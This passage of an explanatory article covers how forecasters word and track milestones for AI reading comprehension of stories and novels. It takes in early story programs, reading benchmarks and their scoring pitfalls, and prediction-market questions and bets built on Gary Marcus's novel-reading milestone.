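# Forecasting when AI will understand stories and long texts, and tracking whether it does

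## What it means to forecast machine reading

Machine reading is the ability of a computer program to take in a text, anything from a paragraph to a novel, and answer questions about it. Researchers have worked on it since at least the early 1970s, and predictions of when a program would read as well as a person are about as old. Today's programs are language models, which learn from enormous collections of text and produce text of their own.

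A forecast of machine reading needs a milestone, which is a stated level of ability that forecasters try to predict when AI will reach. One example is answering questions about a newly published novel as reliably as an attentive reader, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has proposed a similar milestone. "Understands literature" is too vague to be a milestone, because two people could watch the same system and disagree about whether it does.

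Researchers track a system's progress and compare systems with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of texts and questions with a scoring rule. One example is QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions on long articles and stories. The human baseline is the score that people reach on the same benchmark under stated conditions. If forty paid readers, with the text in front of them and no time limit, get 92% of the questions right, the baseline is 92%. A hurried group working from memory would produce a different baseline.

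### One story and five kinds of question

The form of a question matters a good deal to what a score means. Take this story, invented for the purpose:

> Ruth's father kept the spare key to the boathouse under a blue flowerpot. On Friday he told her, for the third time, that nobody was to take the boat out until the ice had cleared. On Saturday morning the flowerpot stood a foot to the left of its ring of dust. At lunch Ruth, whose sleeves were wet to the elbow, said she had spent the morning reading. "It must have been a very good book," said her father, and passed her a towel.

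In the simplest kind of test, the system answers a question by copying a stretch of the text, called an answer span. If the question is where Ruth's father kept the spare key, the answer span is "under a blue flowerpot." A program can easily score these answers by comparing them with the correct words. But this format only works when the answer appears in the text, so it can't test whether a system knows what Ruth did on Saturday, which the story never states. A system can also do well by looking for the sentence that shares the most words with the question.

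In a multiple-choice test, the answer doesn't have to be a span of the text. For example: Why does the father pass Ruth a towel? (a) He wants her to dry the dishes. (b) He has noticed her sleeves and guessed where she has been. (c) She has spilled her drink. (d) She asked for one. This question is about something the story leaves unsaid, and scoring is still mechanical. But guessing inflates scores. With four options, a system that knows the answers to a share *k* of the questions and guesses evenly at the rest will score *k* + (1 − *k*)/4 on average, so a score of 70% corresponds to knowing 60%. The options can also hint at the answer. Somebody who had never seen the story might well pick (b), because it is the longest and the only one that suggests a larger story. In *NARRABENCH*, a survey of tests of narrative understanding, Hamilton, Wilkens and Piper (2025) observe that most evaluations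 use multiple choice because it is efficient, and that researchers increasingly distrust it as a measure of comprehension.

A test might ask what the father means by his remark about the book and require the system to answer in its own words. Without options to choose from, a good answer (he knows that she is lying and is letting her know it) is fairly strong evidence that the system followed the story. But such an answer is harder to score. A program that compares it word by word with a reference answer will mark down a correct response that is worded unexpectedly, so a person or a second language model has to judge, and either can make mistakes.

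A test can also ask the system to mark claims true or false. "Ruth spent Saturday morning reading" is a useful claim because the story contains nearly those words, but they are almost certainly a lie. A system that only matches words will mark it true. However, random guessing would score about 50% on such a test, and a correct answer doesn't show how the system reached it. The claims must also be written carefully. "Ruth took the boat out" looks true, but wet sleeves would also fit a failed attempt to launch it.

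Last, the system can write a summary. "A father hides a key, warns his daughter about the ice and hands her a towel at lunch" contains no false statement but misses the point of the story. A summary tests more directly than the other forms whether a system can tell what matters across the whole text. It is also the hardest form to score, because good summaries of the same story differ, and a summary may leave out a point that the system understood.

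### Finding, linking and inferring

Forecasts about reading often run together three abilities that may arrive years apart.

The first ability is finding a stated fact, such as where the key is. The second is linking facts that lie far apart. To explain how Ruth could have got into the boathouse, a reader has to connect the key in the first sentence with the shifted flowerpot in the third. This is easy when the sentences are so close, but in a novel the key might come on page 10 and the ring of dust on page 200, and the question "How did she get in?" would share almost no words with either passage. The third ability is inferring what the text leaves unsaid, such as Ruth's motive for lying, the irony in the father's remark, and what the reader takes the story to be about.

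A model cannot link parts of a text that it cannot take in. Models process text in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* puts a token at roughly three-quarters of an English word, so a novel of 90,000 words is about 120,000 tokens. The context window is the most text, in tokens, that a model can take in at once. A window of 8,000 tokens holds about 6,000 words, enough for a short story. Length is largely no longer the obstacle for single novels. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, the documentation for a model released in September 2026, gives a window of one million tokens, or about eight such novels, and LLM Reference's *Claude Fable Models by Anthropic* lists the same size for the November successor, Fable 5.2. Many of Google's Gemini models have windows at least as large, according to Google's *Long context*.

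A model can fit a novel into its context window without understanding it. Google Cloud's *Long context* advertises "near-perfect retrieval (>99%)" for Gemini, and retrieval is the first of the three abilities. A system can pass a retrieval test by finding a planted or stated fact. For example, a tester might insert the sentence about the flowerpot into a 500-page report on drainage and then ask where the key is. A near-perfect score on that test is very weak evidence that the same model would catch the father's irony.

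Readers also disagree about what they infer from a story, such as whether a father is angry or amused. Hamilton and colleagues sort questions by how much freedom the answer allows. Some questions have a single correct answer, such as a character's name. Others draw answers that cluster around a central tendency, and others, such as the intent behind a story, have a range of defensible answers that depends on context. They listed fifty tasks that make up narrative understanding, surveyed 78 benchmarks, and estimated that these covered only about 27% of the tasks well. Most existing benchmarks test a story's content with single-answer questions, and almost none test style, perspective or how a story builds suspense. A high score on the usual benchmarks therefore supports a narrower claim than "it can read fiction", and a forecaster who wants to make the wider claim has to decide in advance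 whose interpretation will count.

Saturation and contamination can also spoil a benchmark that was sound when it was published. A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score too high for it to separate them. If three rivals score 97%, 98% and 98%, a forecaster will learn almost nothing from the next model's score. A benchmark is contaminated when its texts, questions or answers appear in a model's training data. For example, a model trained on study guides to *Great Expectations* can name Pip's secret benefactor without using the copy of the novel it was given.

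### The story programs of the 1970s

Research on story understanding began with inference, the hardest of the three abilities to test. *Toward A Model Of Children's Story Comprehension* (Charniak, 1972), a thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), started from how a person answers questions about children's stories. In one example, Janet wants Jack's paints. She looks at the picture he is painting and tells him that the paints make it look funny. A child can see that Janet hopes Jack will give up the paints, though her plan isn't in the text. Charniak's model connected the story to background knowledge about the world and was meant to raise and answer important questions as the story went along. *Infants in Children Stories* (Meyer, 1972), also from MIT, defined understanding a story as being able to answer questions about it. Reading benchmarks still depend on this definition,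 which is convenient because researchers can check answers but cannot inspect understanding.

The obstacle was the amount of knowledge that even a dull story requires. Charniak's 1975 paper *Organization and Inference in a Frame-Like System of Common Sense Knowledge* works through the example of shopping at a supermarket. A prankster takes the groceries out of Jack's cart and leaves them on the floor, and Jack puts them back. A program that holds only the usual steps of shopping (take a cart, put each item in it, go to the checkout) cannot explain why he does this. It also needs the information that a cart is for moving goods and that the goods must be in the cart for it to move them.

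At Yale, the computer scientist Roger Schank and the psychologist Robert Abelson proposed to package such knowledge in scripts. Bower (1979) summarised a script as the memory structure that holds a person's general knowledge of a routine situation, with standard roles and props. In the restaurant script, the customer sits down, gets a menu, orders, eats, pays and leaves. Lehnert's *What Makes SAM Run?*, also from 1975, described how the Yale program SAM (Script Applier Mechanism) used this script to answer questions. In one story of eight short sentences, John goes to a restaurant, the hostess seats him and hands him a menu, he orders lobster, the service is quick, and he leaves a large tip and goes. The story does not mention eating or a bill. When asked what John ate, SAM answered "Lobster", and when asked who paid the bill, it answered "John".

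SAM matched each sentence to a step of the script and filled in the missing steps between them, which produced a chain of causes and effects. For "why" questions it used a small hierarchy of goals, with eating at the top and steps such as ordering, paying and leaving below. It answered with the next goal one level up or, if there was none, the next goal on the same level. Asked why John went to the restaurant, it answered "so he could eat", because going there leads up to eating. Asked why he paid, it answered "so he could leave", because he had already eaten and no higher goal remained.

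The method could not handle anything outside its scripts. Lehnert pointed out that answering "Why did John order a hamburger?" requires information that no restaurant script contains. Odd events were a worse problem, because SAM had no general way to distinguish smoke coming out of a wall, which means something is wrong, from smoke coming out of the barbecue pit in a steak house, which is normal. In *Plans*, Schank and Abelson conceded that nobody could write a script for every possible story, and that people cope with situations they have never met before.

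In *Cognition, Computers, and Car Bombs*, a memoir from the 1990s, Lehnert recalled that SAM in 1975 had one script and the vocabulary for two or three stories. The team had written the stories to suit the program and had tried its question-answering rules only on the questions it presented. The researchers regarded SAM as a demonstration and expected that somebody would later make such systems robust, but Lehnert came to notice that nobody had made progress on the problem in five, ten or fifteen years.

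SAM's answers about the lobster are therefore real inferences, but they provide almost no evidence about reading in general. To get that evidence, someone other than the builders has to choose the texts. Lehnert's field did this in 1991, when fifteen laboratories ran their systems on 100 news reports about terrorism that none of the developers had seen, and a scoring program compared the facts each system extracted with a hand-made answer key. Lehnert called this the first attempt at a serious evaluation in natural language processing.

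### A machine able to read Shakespeare

The best-known early prediction that touches on reading comes from the same period. Darrach (1970), writing in the November 20 issue of *Life* magazine, quoted Marvin Minsky, a leading AI researcher at MIT, as expecting "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. Among other things, it would be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and tell a joke. In 1978, at the end of that range, the state of the art was still close to the example of John and the lobster.

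Minsky denied having said it. Muehlhauser (2016), in a study of past AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, collected the evidence from histories of the field. Minsky wrote a long rebuttal at the time, and in an interview published in 1997 he called the quotation "made up". The *Life* article gives other grounds for doubt. It calls Alan Turing "Ronald", and it describes a robot at work, though one of the researchers involved said the laboratory never demonstrated this for Darrach. Muehlhauser also notes that Minsky's later memory of what he had expected in 1970 may not be accurate. Minsky was certainly an optimist. In 1967 he had written that within a generation the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved", and that sentence, unlike the quotation in *Life*, is safe to cite as his forecast.

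Even if the quotation had been genuine, the forecast would have been hard to score. It gave a clear range of dates, three to eight years, but no probability and no test of whether a machine can read Shakespeare. To pass, the machine might only have to say who kills Polonius, or it might have to discuss why Hamlet waits so long to kill Claudius.

### A date, a probability or a score

Metaculus, an online platform where thousands of people forecast future events, generally words its questions in one of three ways. Applied to reading, they look like this:

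- When will a system first score 90% on a given benchmark? The forecast is a date.
- Will a system score 90% on it before January 1, 2030? The forecast is a probability.
- What will the best score on it be on January 1, 2030? The forecast is a score.

Probabilities for several dates show a forecaster's uncertainty, which a single date leaves out. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance of the milestone by the end of 2027, 50% by the end of 2030 and 80% by the end of 2035. The median date is the end of 2030, but the forecaster sees a 20% chance that the milestone will come more than five years after that. Someone else with the same median might think anything after 2032 nearly impossible. A forecast of benchmark scores can be turned into a probability for a milestone if the milestone is a threshold on the same benchmark. The chance of reaching 90% by a date is the chance that the best score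 so far is at least 90% on that date. If the milestone is "can read a novel", the score forecast isn't enough, because someone still has to argue that 90% on the benchmark amounts to reading a novel.

To resolve a question is to settle it once the outcome is known. The resolution criteria are the written rules that define which outcome counts, and the resolution source is the person, leaderboard or document used to settle the question. For example, "Yes, if the benchmark's public leaderboard shows a score of 90% or more before January 1, 2030" contains both. Metaculus compares the criteria to a legal contract, because two careful readers who understand them differently are forecasting different things, and one of them will get a bad score through no fault of their own. If the facts remain too unclear, the platform's administrators resolve the question as ambiguous, and if a key assumption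 behind it has proved false, they annul it. No one receives a score in either case.

The community prediction is the combined forecast of everyone who has answered. On Metaculus it is based on the median of their forecasts, with more weight on recent ones. Suppose five people put the chance of a milestone at 20%, 30%, 40%, 70% and 90%. The plain median is 40%. If the two lowest forecasts are old and count for a quarter as much as the others, the weighted median is 70%, even though nobody has changed their forecast. Anyone who cites a community prediction should therefore give the date they read it.

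## Wording the milestone: when can AI read a novel?

No existing score settles whether a machine can read a novel, so someone has to define the milestone in words. The best-known wording comes from Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology at New York University and a longtime critic of current AI methods. Three public forecasts are based on one sentence of his: a question on Metaculus, a market on the prediction site Manifold, and a bet between Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher formerly at OpenAI. The three are similar, but the same model could pass one and fail another.

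### From a television show to a novel

In June 2014 a chatbot called Eugene Goostman convinced 33% of the judges in a Turing test that they were chatting with a human. It posed as a sarcastic 13-year-old from Odessa and dodged their questions. Interviewed on WKNO FM (2014), Marcus called this "kind of a gullibility test" and suggested another test, in which a machine would watch a YouTube video or a TV broadcast and then answer questions about it.

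Marcus also made the proposal in a *New Yorker* blog post. He later told the story in Scientific American's *The Search for a New Test of Artificial Intelligence*, which gives the goal as a program that could watch "any arbitrary TV program or YouTube video" and answer questions about it. One sample question was why Walter White, in *Breaking Bad*, considered taking out a hit on Jessie. According to Vice's *Forget the Turing Test, We Need a Turing Championship*, Marcus wanted to test machines on new information, "like movies or books that haven't already been summarized on the web."

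About 50 researchers met in Austin in January 2015 to discuss replacements for the Turing test and settled on a competition with several events. One was the Winograd Schema Challenge, in which a program works out what a pronoun refers to in an ambiguous sentence. Researchers regarded 90% as a pass. Four systems entered in 2016, and the best clearly failed with 58%. The vaguer phrase "significant progress" caused more trouble in Metaculus' *2018 Winograd Schema AI challenge* (2016). The 72 forecasters gave it a 33% chance, and the question resolved as ambiguous.

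### Five tasks for Elon Musk

At the end of May 2022 Elon Musk wrote that he expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the range and flexibility of human intelligence, by 2029. Marcus, in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, offered to bet $100,000 against it and listed five things that AI would not be able to do in 2029:

- watch a movie and say accurately what is going on
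- read a novel and answer questions about it
- work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language
- turn arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check

Musk would win if AI managed at least three. Marcus had adapted the list from something he wrote with Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at NYU, at the request of someone working with Metaculus.

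The second task was to "read a novel and reliably answer questions about plot, character, conflicts, motivations, etc." Marcus added that going beyond the literal text would be essential, so a system that only finds stated facts would fail. Such a system could say where Ruth's father kept the key, but not what he meant by his remark about the book.

The rest of the sentence is less precise. "A novel" could be *Treasure Island* or a book published last week. "Reliably" has no number attached, though the letter hints at a standard by defining AGI as having "reliability comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence". The letter also names no judge. Marcus expected to agree on the ground rules once Musk accepted.

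Within days, Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) changed "a novel" to "novels" in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong* and required the system to "show a real understanding of the material." Vivek Wadhwa, a technology writer, had matched Marcus's stake, and others had brought the total to $500,000. Musk had still not replied on June 7. Requiring "real understanding" made the task harder to judge, because a judge sees only the system's answers, and anyone about to lose the bet could say that the answers were right but the understanding wasn't real.

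Readers noticed early on that the sentence didn't say the novel had to be new. In Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 6/14/22* (2022), Scott Alexander took Marcus to mean a novel that nobody had ever discussed, because language models could already talk about famous ones. His example was LaMDA, a Google model that had answered a question about *Les Misérables*. A reader of the blog then checked the answer against the book. LaMDA had said that the factory supervisor's mistreatment of Fantine showed the injustice of her suffering. That fits the musical, in which a male supervisor harasses and fires her. In Victor Hugo's novel, a woman dismisses her with fifty francs, and Fantine accepts the decision as just. The reader suspected the model was drawing on what people say about the musical. One answer can't prove this, but it shows why a famous book makes a poor test.

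### One sentence, three questions

Matthew Barnett had put all five tasks on Metaculus by mid-June 2022. The question about novels keeps the core of Marcus's sentence and sets the deadline at the start of 2030.

On Manifold, where people trade mostly in play money, vluzko's question *By 2029, will any AI be able to read a novel* quotes Marcus's sentence in full and adds, "Judgment will be by me, not Gary Marcus." One trader objected that a chatbot could pass by absorbing every study guide to *Macbeth*. vluzko answered that the test would use a novel published after the model's training, with the entire text in the prompt. When the trader asked whether the answers had to match an undergraduate thesis, vluzko said the test would be question-and-answer, with no long-form writing.

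The third version appeared on December 30, 2024, in Marcus and Brundage's *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, which lists ten tasks. If AI systems can perform at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If not, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. Task 2 is to read new mainstream novels, without reading reviews, and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text "in ways that would be clear to ordinary people".

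| | Metaculus (headline) | Manifold (vluzko) | Bet, task 2 (Marcus and Brundage) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | "A novel" | A novel published after the model's training | New mainstream novels |
| Permitted help | Not in the headline | Entire novel in the prompt | No reviews; some tailoring of the system at reasonable cost |
| Kind of question | "Questions about it" | Marcus's 2022 list, in question-and-answer form | Same list, at the level of ordinary readers |
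| Threshold | "Reliably" | "Reliably" | "Reliably" |
| Judge | Metaculus | The market's creator | A panel that both men accept |
| Date | Before 2030 | End of 2029 | End of 2027 |

In an imagined test in March 2027, a company gives its latest model the full text of a detective novel published the week before, with no access to the web. The model answers 46 of 50 questions correctly, most of them about motives and clues, but one of its four wrong answers describes a conversation that isn't in the book.

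vluzko could reasonably settle the market as Yes. The text and the format match the announced test, and 92% is a high score. Metaculus might agree, or might decide that success on a single novel doesn't amount to "reliably". The panel for the bet has more reason to refuse. Task 2 calls for novels in the plural, and it describes itself as similar to the movie task, which forbids "making up anything that didn't actually happen". A strict judge could fail the model for the invented conversation alone.

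Small changes to the story would produce other disagreements. If the model had searched the web and found a review, the bet's rules would disqualify it, but vluzko's published conditions don't mention searching. If the result came in June 2028, it would be too late for the bet but in time for the other two. If no company ran such a test, the panel could still count the task as done, because Marcus and Brundage want to know whether a task is feasible at modest cost, even if nobody has tried it. They suggest a budget of $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work.

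### How the odds moved

The forecasts started high. In June 2022, two weeks after the letter, Astral Codex Ten reported that Metaculus forecasters thought Musk would probably win if he took the bet. Barnett's Metaculus question, *Will AI be able to read a novel and reliably answer questions*, stood at 99% in October 2024, with 397 forecasters, and at 99% again that December, with 402. The latest known value, from October 2025, is 99.8%, with 415 forecasters. The implied chance of failure fell from 1 in 100 to 1 in 500 over that year.

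Manifold stood at 96% in April 2025. Someone who buys Yes at that price earns about 4% and may have to wait until the end of 2029 to collect it, so traders have little reason to push the price higher. They also have to guess how one particular person will judge the question. The gap between 96% and 99% therefore probably doesn't mean that they had more doubts about AI.

In the comments on the market, one skeptical trader described giving ChatGPT a short riddle. A man walks past a mental hospital every day and hears the patients chanting "10, 10, 10" behind a fence. He looks through a hole, somebody pokes him in the eye with a stick, and the chant changes to "11, 11, 11". ChatGPT called the numbers arbitrary and missed that the patients were counting their victims. The trader argued that longer stories would be exponentially harder and that progress would level off. In early 2025 another trader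 posted an answer from DeepSeek R1, a newer Chinese model, which explained the count correctly. The prediction of a plateau did badly, although R1 may have seen the riddle in training, since it had been on a public page for months.

A 99% probability for "before 2030" does almost nothing to narrow down when in that period the milestone will arrive. A related Metaculus question, *When will an AI model capable of autonomously generating accurate and complete*, asks for the date when the public will have easy access to a model that can summarize whole books correctly without human help. By December 2024, 21 people had answered, and their median date was August 16, 2025. The middle half of the forecast ran from November 14, 2024, to February 17, 2027. Since the first of those dates had passed, forecasters were giving about a one-in-four chance that the milestone had already arrived without anyone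 settling the question. That is plausible, because words such as "accurate", "complete" and "commonly available" are open to interpretation.

### Sure of the task, doubtful of the bet

In January 2025, 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* together gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. The same page listed the novel question at 99%. These forecasts are compatible, only in small part because their deadlines are two years apart.

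To win, Brundage needs AI to succeed at eight of the ten tasks. Three of them are writing Pulitzer-caliber books, writing Oscar-caliber screenplays and making Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries, all with little or no human involvement. If AI fails at all three, Brundage loses, no matter how well it can read. If it succeeds at only one of them, it must also succeed at all seven other tasks for him to win.

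A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a forecaster in January 2025 gave each of those seven tasks, including the novel, a 95% chance, gave each of the three prize-level tasks 10%, and treated them all as independent. The chance of at least eight successes would be about 20%, close to the 17% that Metaculus forecasters gave Brundage. Becoming certain that AI would succeed at the novel task would raise that chance by only about one percentage point. Real tasks aren't independent, since a model that can write a prize-winning novel can presumably read one, so the figure is only a guide.

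By contrast, the 2022 challenge required AI to complete only three of its five tasks. In October 2024, the community prediction for Barnett's *Will an AI be able to work as a competent cook* was 27%, yet forecasters gave AI a 96% chance of completing at least three tasks. The movie and novel tasks were both at 99%, so AI would probably need only one success among the other three. A forecast on a group of tasks therefore depends heavily on how many AI is allowed to miss.

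The terms of the bet are weak evidence of what the two men believe. At these stakes, someone who cared only about the money should take Brundage's side if they put Brundage's chance of winning above 20,000/22,000, or about 91%. They should take Marcus's side if they put it anywhere below that, which covers nearly every opinion a person might hold. Marcus and Brundage advise readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds. Even the 91% is only a loose guide to Brundage's confidence, because both men promised to donate their sums whoever wins, so the loser gives up only the choice of charity.

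### Where things stand

As of December 2026, none of the three has a known verdict. The bet has more than a year to run, and the judges may take months after that to decide. The other two could resolve Yes early, but they cannot resolve No until the end of 2029.

The latest public comments on the reading task date from the end of 2025. In *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, Marcus (2025) had predicted that no single system would solve more than four of the ten tasks that year, and said he wouldn't be shocked if none were reliably solved. In September 2025, traders in a related market listed on Manifold's *Gary Marcus 2029 AI predications* gave a 28% chance that an AI would solve more than four by the end of the year. Marcus later reported in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026* that no system had solved more than four, "or maybe any". Taylor's annual review of such forecasts, *2025 in AI predictions*,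 marked the prediction correct but added that AI could "perhaps" pass the reading task.

Two people judged the same models against the same sentence, and one thought the task might be done while the other doubted that any of the ten was. Taylor cites no test result for that opinion. Both were describing the models of 2025, so their comments shouldn't be used to judge later models, such as Claude Fable 5.2.

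According to Taylor, Brundage predicted in 2025 that by the end of 2027 there would be "very roughly, something pretty clearly superhuman in most respects". Such a system would win the bet if "most respects" included at least one of the three prize-level tasks.

### Did the goal move?

People often complain that critics such as Marcus change the goal whenever AI reaches it. Readers can check this by comparing the successive versions of the milestone sentence.

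The complaint mostly fails for the reading task. In 2014, when no program could discuss a novel in any useful way, Marcus was already asking for books that nobody had summarized on the web. So the requirements that the novel be new and that the system not read reviews are not a reaction to models learning to discuss the classics. Two of the changes in the 2024 version make the task easier, by requiring mainstream novels and questions whose answers would be clear to ordinary people. A trader on Manifold had joked that it would be a long wait for an intelligent answer to who the protagonist of Vladimir Nabokov's *Pale Fire* is, but the terms of the bet don't require a model to answer that question.

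The complaint is stronger when applied to the lists as a whole. In 2022, completing three of five tasks was enough for AGI. In 2024, Marcus and Brundage agreed that completing eight of ten would be strong evidence of it, and the ten included tasks that almost no one has managed. The 2024 movie task kept the 2022 requirement that the system say accurately what was going on, and added that it must know when to laugh and summarize the plot without spoilers. A reader of the bet told Marcus, "You probably got a good deal there Gary," and commented that the prize-level tasks went well beyond AGI.

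Marcus's bar for AGI did go up between 2022 and 2024, but the change is partly defensible. The 2024 list draws on an earlier set of criteria for AI that matches leading humans, which is a stronger claim than the one Musk made in 2022 and so calls for harder tasks. Musk's own claim had also become stronger. In April 2024 he guessed that AI would be smarter than any single human by around the end of 2025, and Marcus (2024), in *Superhuman AGI is not nigh*, offered to bet him $1 million that it would not. Brundage also accepted the list, and he and Marcus dropped the cooking task, which had the lowest Metaculus odds of the 2022 tasks quoted here.

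Marcus's defenders can also reply that the standard included "reliably" from the start, so a model that reads some novels well and others badly never met it. The 2022 letter does include the word. The 2014 wording, "any arbitrary TV program", would also have ruled out a system that handled nine programs and failed on the tenth.

However, the word "reliably" can't do much to settle an argument without a number. Suppose attentive people get 94% on the questions where the imagined model got 92%. An optimist will call the model human-level. A skeptic will point to the conversation it invented and say that people rarely make up scenes in a book they have just read. Both are using "reliably" in a normal way. The fairest reading is probably the one in Marcus's own definition of AGI, reliability comparable to a person's, because it can be turned into a human baseline and a count of errors. Nobody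 did this in 2022, so neither Marcus nor his critics can show whether he moved the threshold.

### A checklist for wording the question

The sample clauses in italics fit together into one question that two strangers could settle the same way.

1. Say which texts count, how new they must be and who picks them. *The judges draw ten novels for general readers by lot from a bestseller list. Each novel first appeared after the model's release.*

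2. Say what help the system may have. This covers web access, reviews, special tuning and cost. *A single publicly available system receives the full text of each novel and has no access to the web.*

3. Describe the questions, including how many go beyond what the text states. People disagree about motives, so it is worth trying the questions on readers first and dropping those on which attentive readers split. *There are fifty short-answer questions per novel, and the text states the answer to no more than twenty of them.*

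4. Replace "reliably" with a number, and tie it to people. The number of questions matters too. A score of 46 out of 50 is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 81% to 97%, while 460 out of 500 narrows this to roughly 89% to 94%. *The system's overall score is at least as high as the median score of twenty paid readers who have the book in front of them, and it invents events no more often than they do.*

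5. Name a judge who has nothing riding on the answer, and a substitute. The creator of the Manifold market on Marcus's 2029 predictions planned to settle it by "general consensus", admitted that this was not well defined, and promised not to bet. *Three judges who hold no position on the question decide by majority, and Metaculus replaces any who withdraw.*

6. Give an exact date, and say what has to happen by then. Marcus wrote "in 2029", and vluzko had to decide whether that meant the start or the end of the year. *The model is publicly available before January 1, 2030, and the judges finish testing by June 30, 2030.*

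7. Decide in advance what happens if nobody runs the test. The question could resolve as No, the platform could annul it, or the judges could estimate whether a system would have passed. These are three different forecasts. *If no test takes place, Metaculus annuls the question.*

8. Ask about one task at a time. If the question has to cover several, publish the odds for each of them next to the odds for the bundle, so that nobody mistakes doubt about a Nobel-caliber discovery for doubt about reading.

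9. Put a date on every later clarification and leave the original text visible. Marcus did this in June 2024, adding to the 2022 letter, in marked italics, that a single system must perform the three tasks. Anyone who made a forecast in 2022 can see which words they were forecasting on.

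## Tests on short passages and the first claims of human-level reading

Marcus's milestone requires a whole novel, but the best-known reading benchmarks of the 2010s used passages of a paragraph or a page. In January 2018, Alibaba and Microsoft each had a system that scored higher than people on one of them, and reporters wrote that computers could now read better than humans. The scores were correct, but their meaning depends on how the benchmark's builders marked the answers and where they got the human score.

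### Stories by hand, questions by the million

*MCTest* (Richardson, Burges and Renshaw, 2013) used fiction because a system can usually find the answers only in the story itself, which is much the same reason Marcus wanted new books. Online workers wrote 500 stories simple enough for a young child, with 2,000 multiple-choice questions. Later papers sometimes give the size as 660 stories because the released archive includes another set of 160.

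That was far too few to train a neural network. In *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend* (2015), Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues at Google DeepMind found a way to get questions without writing any. The CNN and Daily Mail websites print a few bullet points summarizing each article. The researchers removed a name from a bullet point and had the system fill in the blank using the article. They got about 1.4 million of these questions, called cloze questions, from about 300,000 articles.

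A system can fill some blanks without reading the article. For example, a reader familiar with the Daily Mail could guess that the missing word in "Can fish oils help fight prostate X?" is "cancer". Hermann and colleagues therefore replaced every name with a code such as "ent212" and kept reshuffling the codes, so that a system could learn who had done what only from the article. They wrote that performance on this material "truly measures reading comprehension capability".

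Chen, Bolton and Manning (2016), in *A Thorough Examination of the CNN/Daily Mail Reading Comprehension Task*, checked by sorting 100 of the CNN questions by hand:

- In 13, the words around the blank also surrounded the answer in the article.
- Another 41 paraphrased a single sentence.
- In 19, a partial overlap of words or ideas gave the answer away.
- Only 2 required a reader to put several sentences together.
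- The remaining 25 were ambiguous, too hard for people, or ruined by mistakes in the automatic coding of names.

Chen and colleagues' neural network got 74 of the 100 right, including 69 of the 73 in the first three groups. On the full CNN test it scored 73.6%, which they believed was close to the highest possible score. A benchmark can therefore be saturated at about 75%, and a forecaster who expected scores to keep climbing toward 100% would have been wrong for reasons that had little to do with AI. One hundred questions is a small sample, but 2 in 100 is so low that a larger sample would probably not have changed the conclusion.

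### SQuAD and the partly right answer

*SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) went back to questions written by people, but on a large scale. The Stanford Question Answering Dataset has 107,785 questions on 536 Wikipedia articles. Paid workers read a paragraph, wrote up to five questions in their own words, and highlighted the answer to each, so every answer is a span of text from the paragraph, like "under a blue flowerpot". SQuAD became one of the most widely used reading benchmarks and had its own line in yearly charts of AI progress.

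SQuAD has two scores. Exact match is the percentage of answers identical to one of the reference answers, ignoring punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the". F1 gives partial credit for shared words. It combines precision, the share of the system's words that are in the reference answer, with recall, the share of the reference answer's words that the system gave:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

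If the reference answer is "movement of the monsoon trough" and the system answers "monsoon trough", exact match is 0. Ignoring "the", the reference has four words, and the system gave two of them and nothing else. Precision is therefore 2/2, recall is 2/4, and F1 is 2 × 1 × 0.5 / 1.5, or about 0.67. If a question has several reference answers, the highest F1 counts. The benchmark's F1 score is the average over all questions.

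A false answer can earn as much partial credit as a correct but shortened one. If the reference is "19 October 1512" and the system picks "21 October 1512" from elsewhere in the paragraph, the two dates share two of their three words, and F1 is again 0.67.

The human baseline came from the same workers. Each test question had answers from at least three people, and Rajpurkar and colleagues treated the second answer as the human attempt and marked it against the others. People scored 77.0% on exact match and 86.8% on F1. They lost points mostly because they included more or fewer words in the answer, as with the monsoon trough, and seldom because they disagreed about what the answer was. For the revised version, SQuAD 1.1, *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020) gives the human scores as 82.304% and 91.221%.

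### Endings and exams

Wikipedia paragraphs rarely have characters with motives. *A Corpus and Cloze Evaluation for Deeper Understanding of Commonsense Stories* (Mostafazadeh, Chambers and colleagues, 2016) introduced the Story Cloze Test, built from everyday stories written by online workers. A system reads four sentences of a story and chooses between two endings. In one story, Jim gets a credit card in college, buys everything with it, owes $10,000 and realizes that he was foolish. In one ending he makes a plan to repay the debt, and in the other he opens another credit card.

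People scored 100%, partly because Mostafazadeh and colleagues collected 13,500 questions and kept only the 3,742 on which three raters agreed. Their best system scored 58.5%, compared with 51.3% for always choosing the first ending. They thought it safe to say that any system that did well would show "some level of deeper story understanding".

Within a year, *The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style* (Schwartz, Sap and colleagues, 2017) reported that a simple program scored 72.4% when given only the two endings, without the stories. The same workers had written both endings, but they wrote differently when told to write a wrong one. Wrong endings were slightly shorter, had fewer pronouns and used more negative words such as "hates". The best system at the time scored only about two points higher than the simple program. If nobody had tested the endings alone, people could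 easily have mistaken that system's score for evidence that it understood the stories.

*RACE* (Lai, Xie and colleagues, 2017) uses questions that teachers wrote to test people. It has 27,933 passages and 97,687 four-option questions from English exams for Chinese students aged 12 to 18. In one passage, Alice Brown hands a letter back to the mailman and says she can't afford the postage. She later explains that her fiancé had put signs on the envelope, so she already knew his news. Students have to say why she handed the letter back. A system that only matches words would wrongly choose the option that repeats her excuse.

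Lai and colleagues had workers classify a sample of the questions, and 59% required some reasoning. Earlier researchers had put the figure for SQuAD at about 20%, but SQuAD was the test that made the news.

### January 2018

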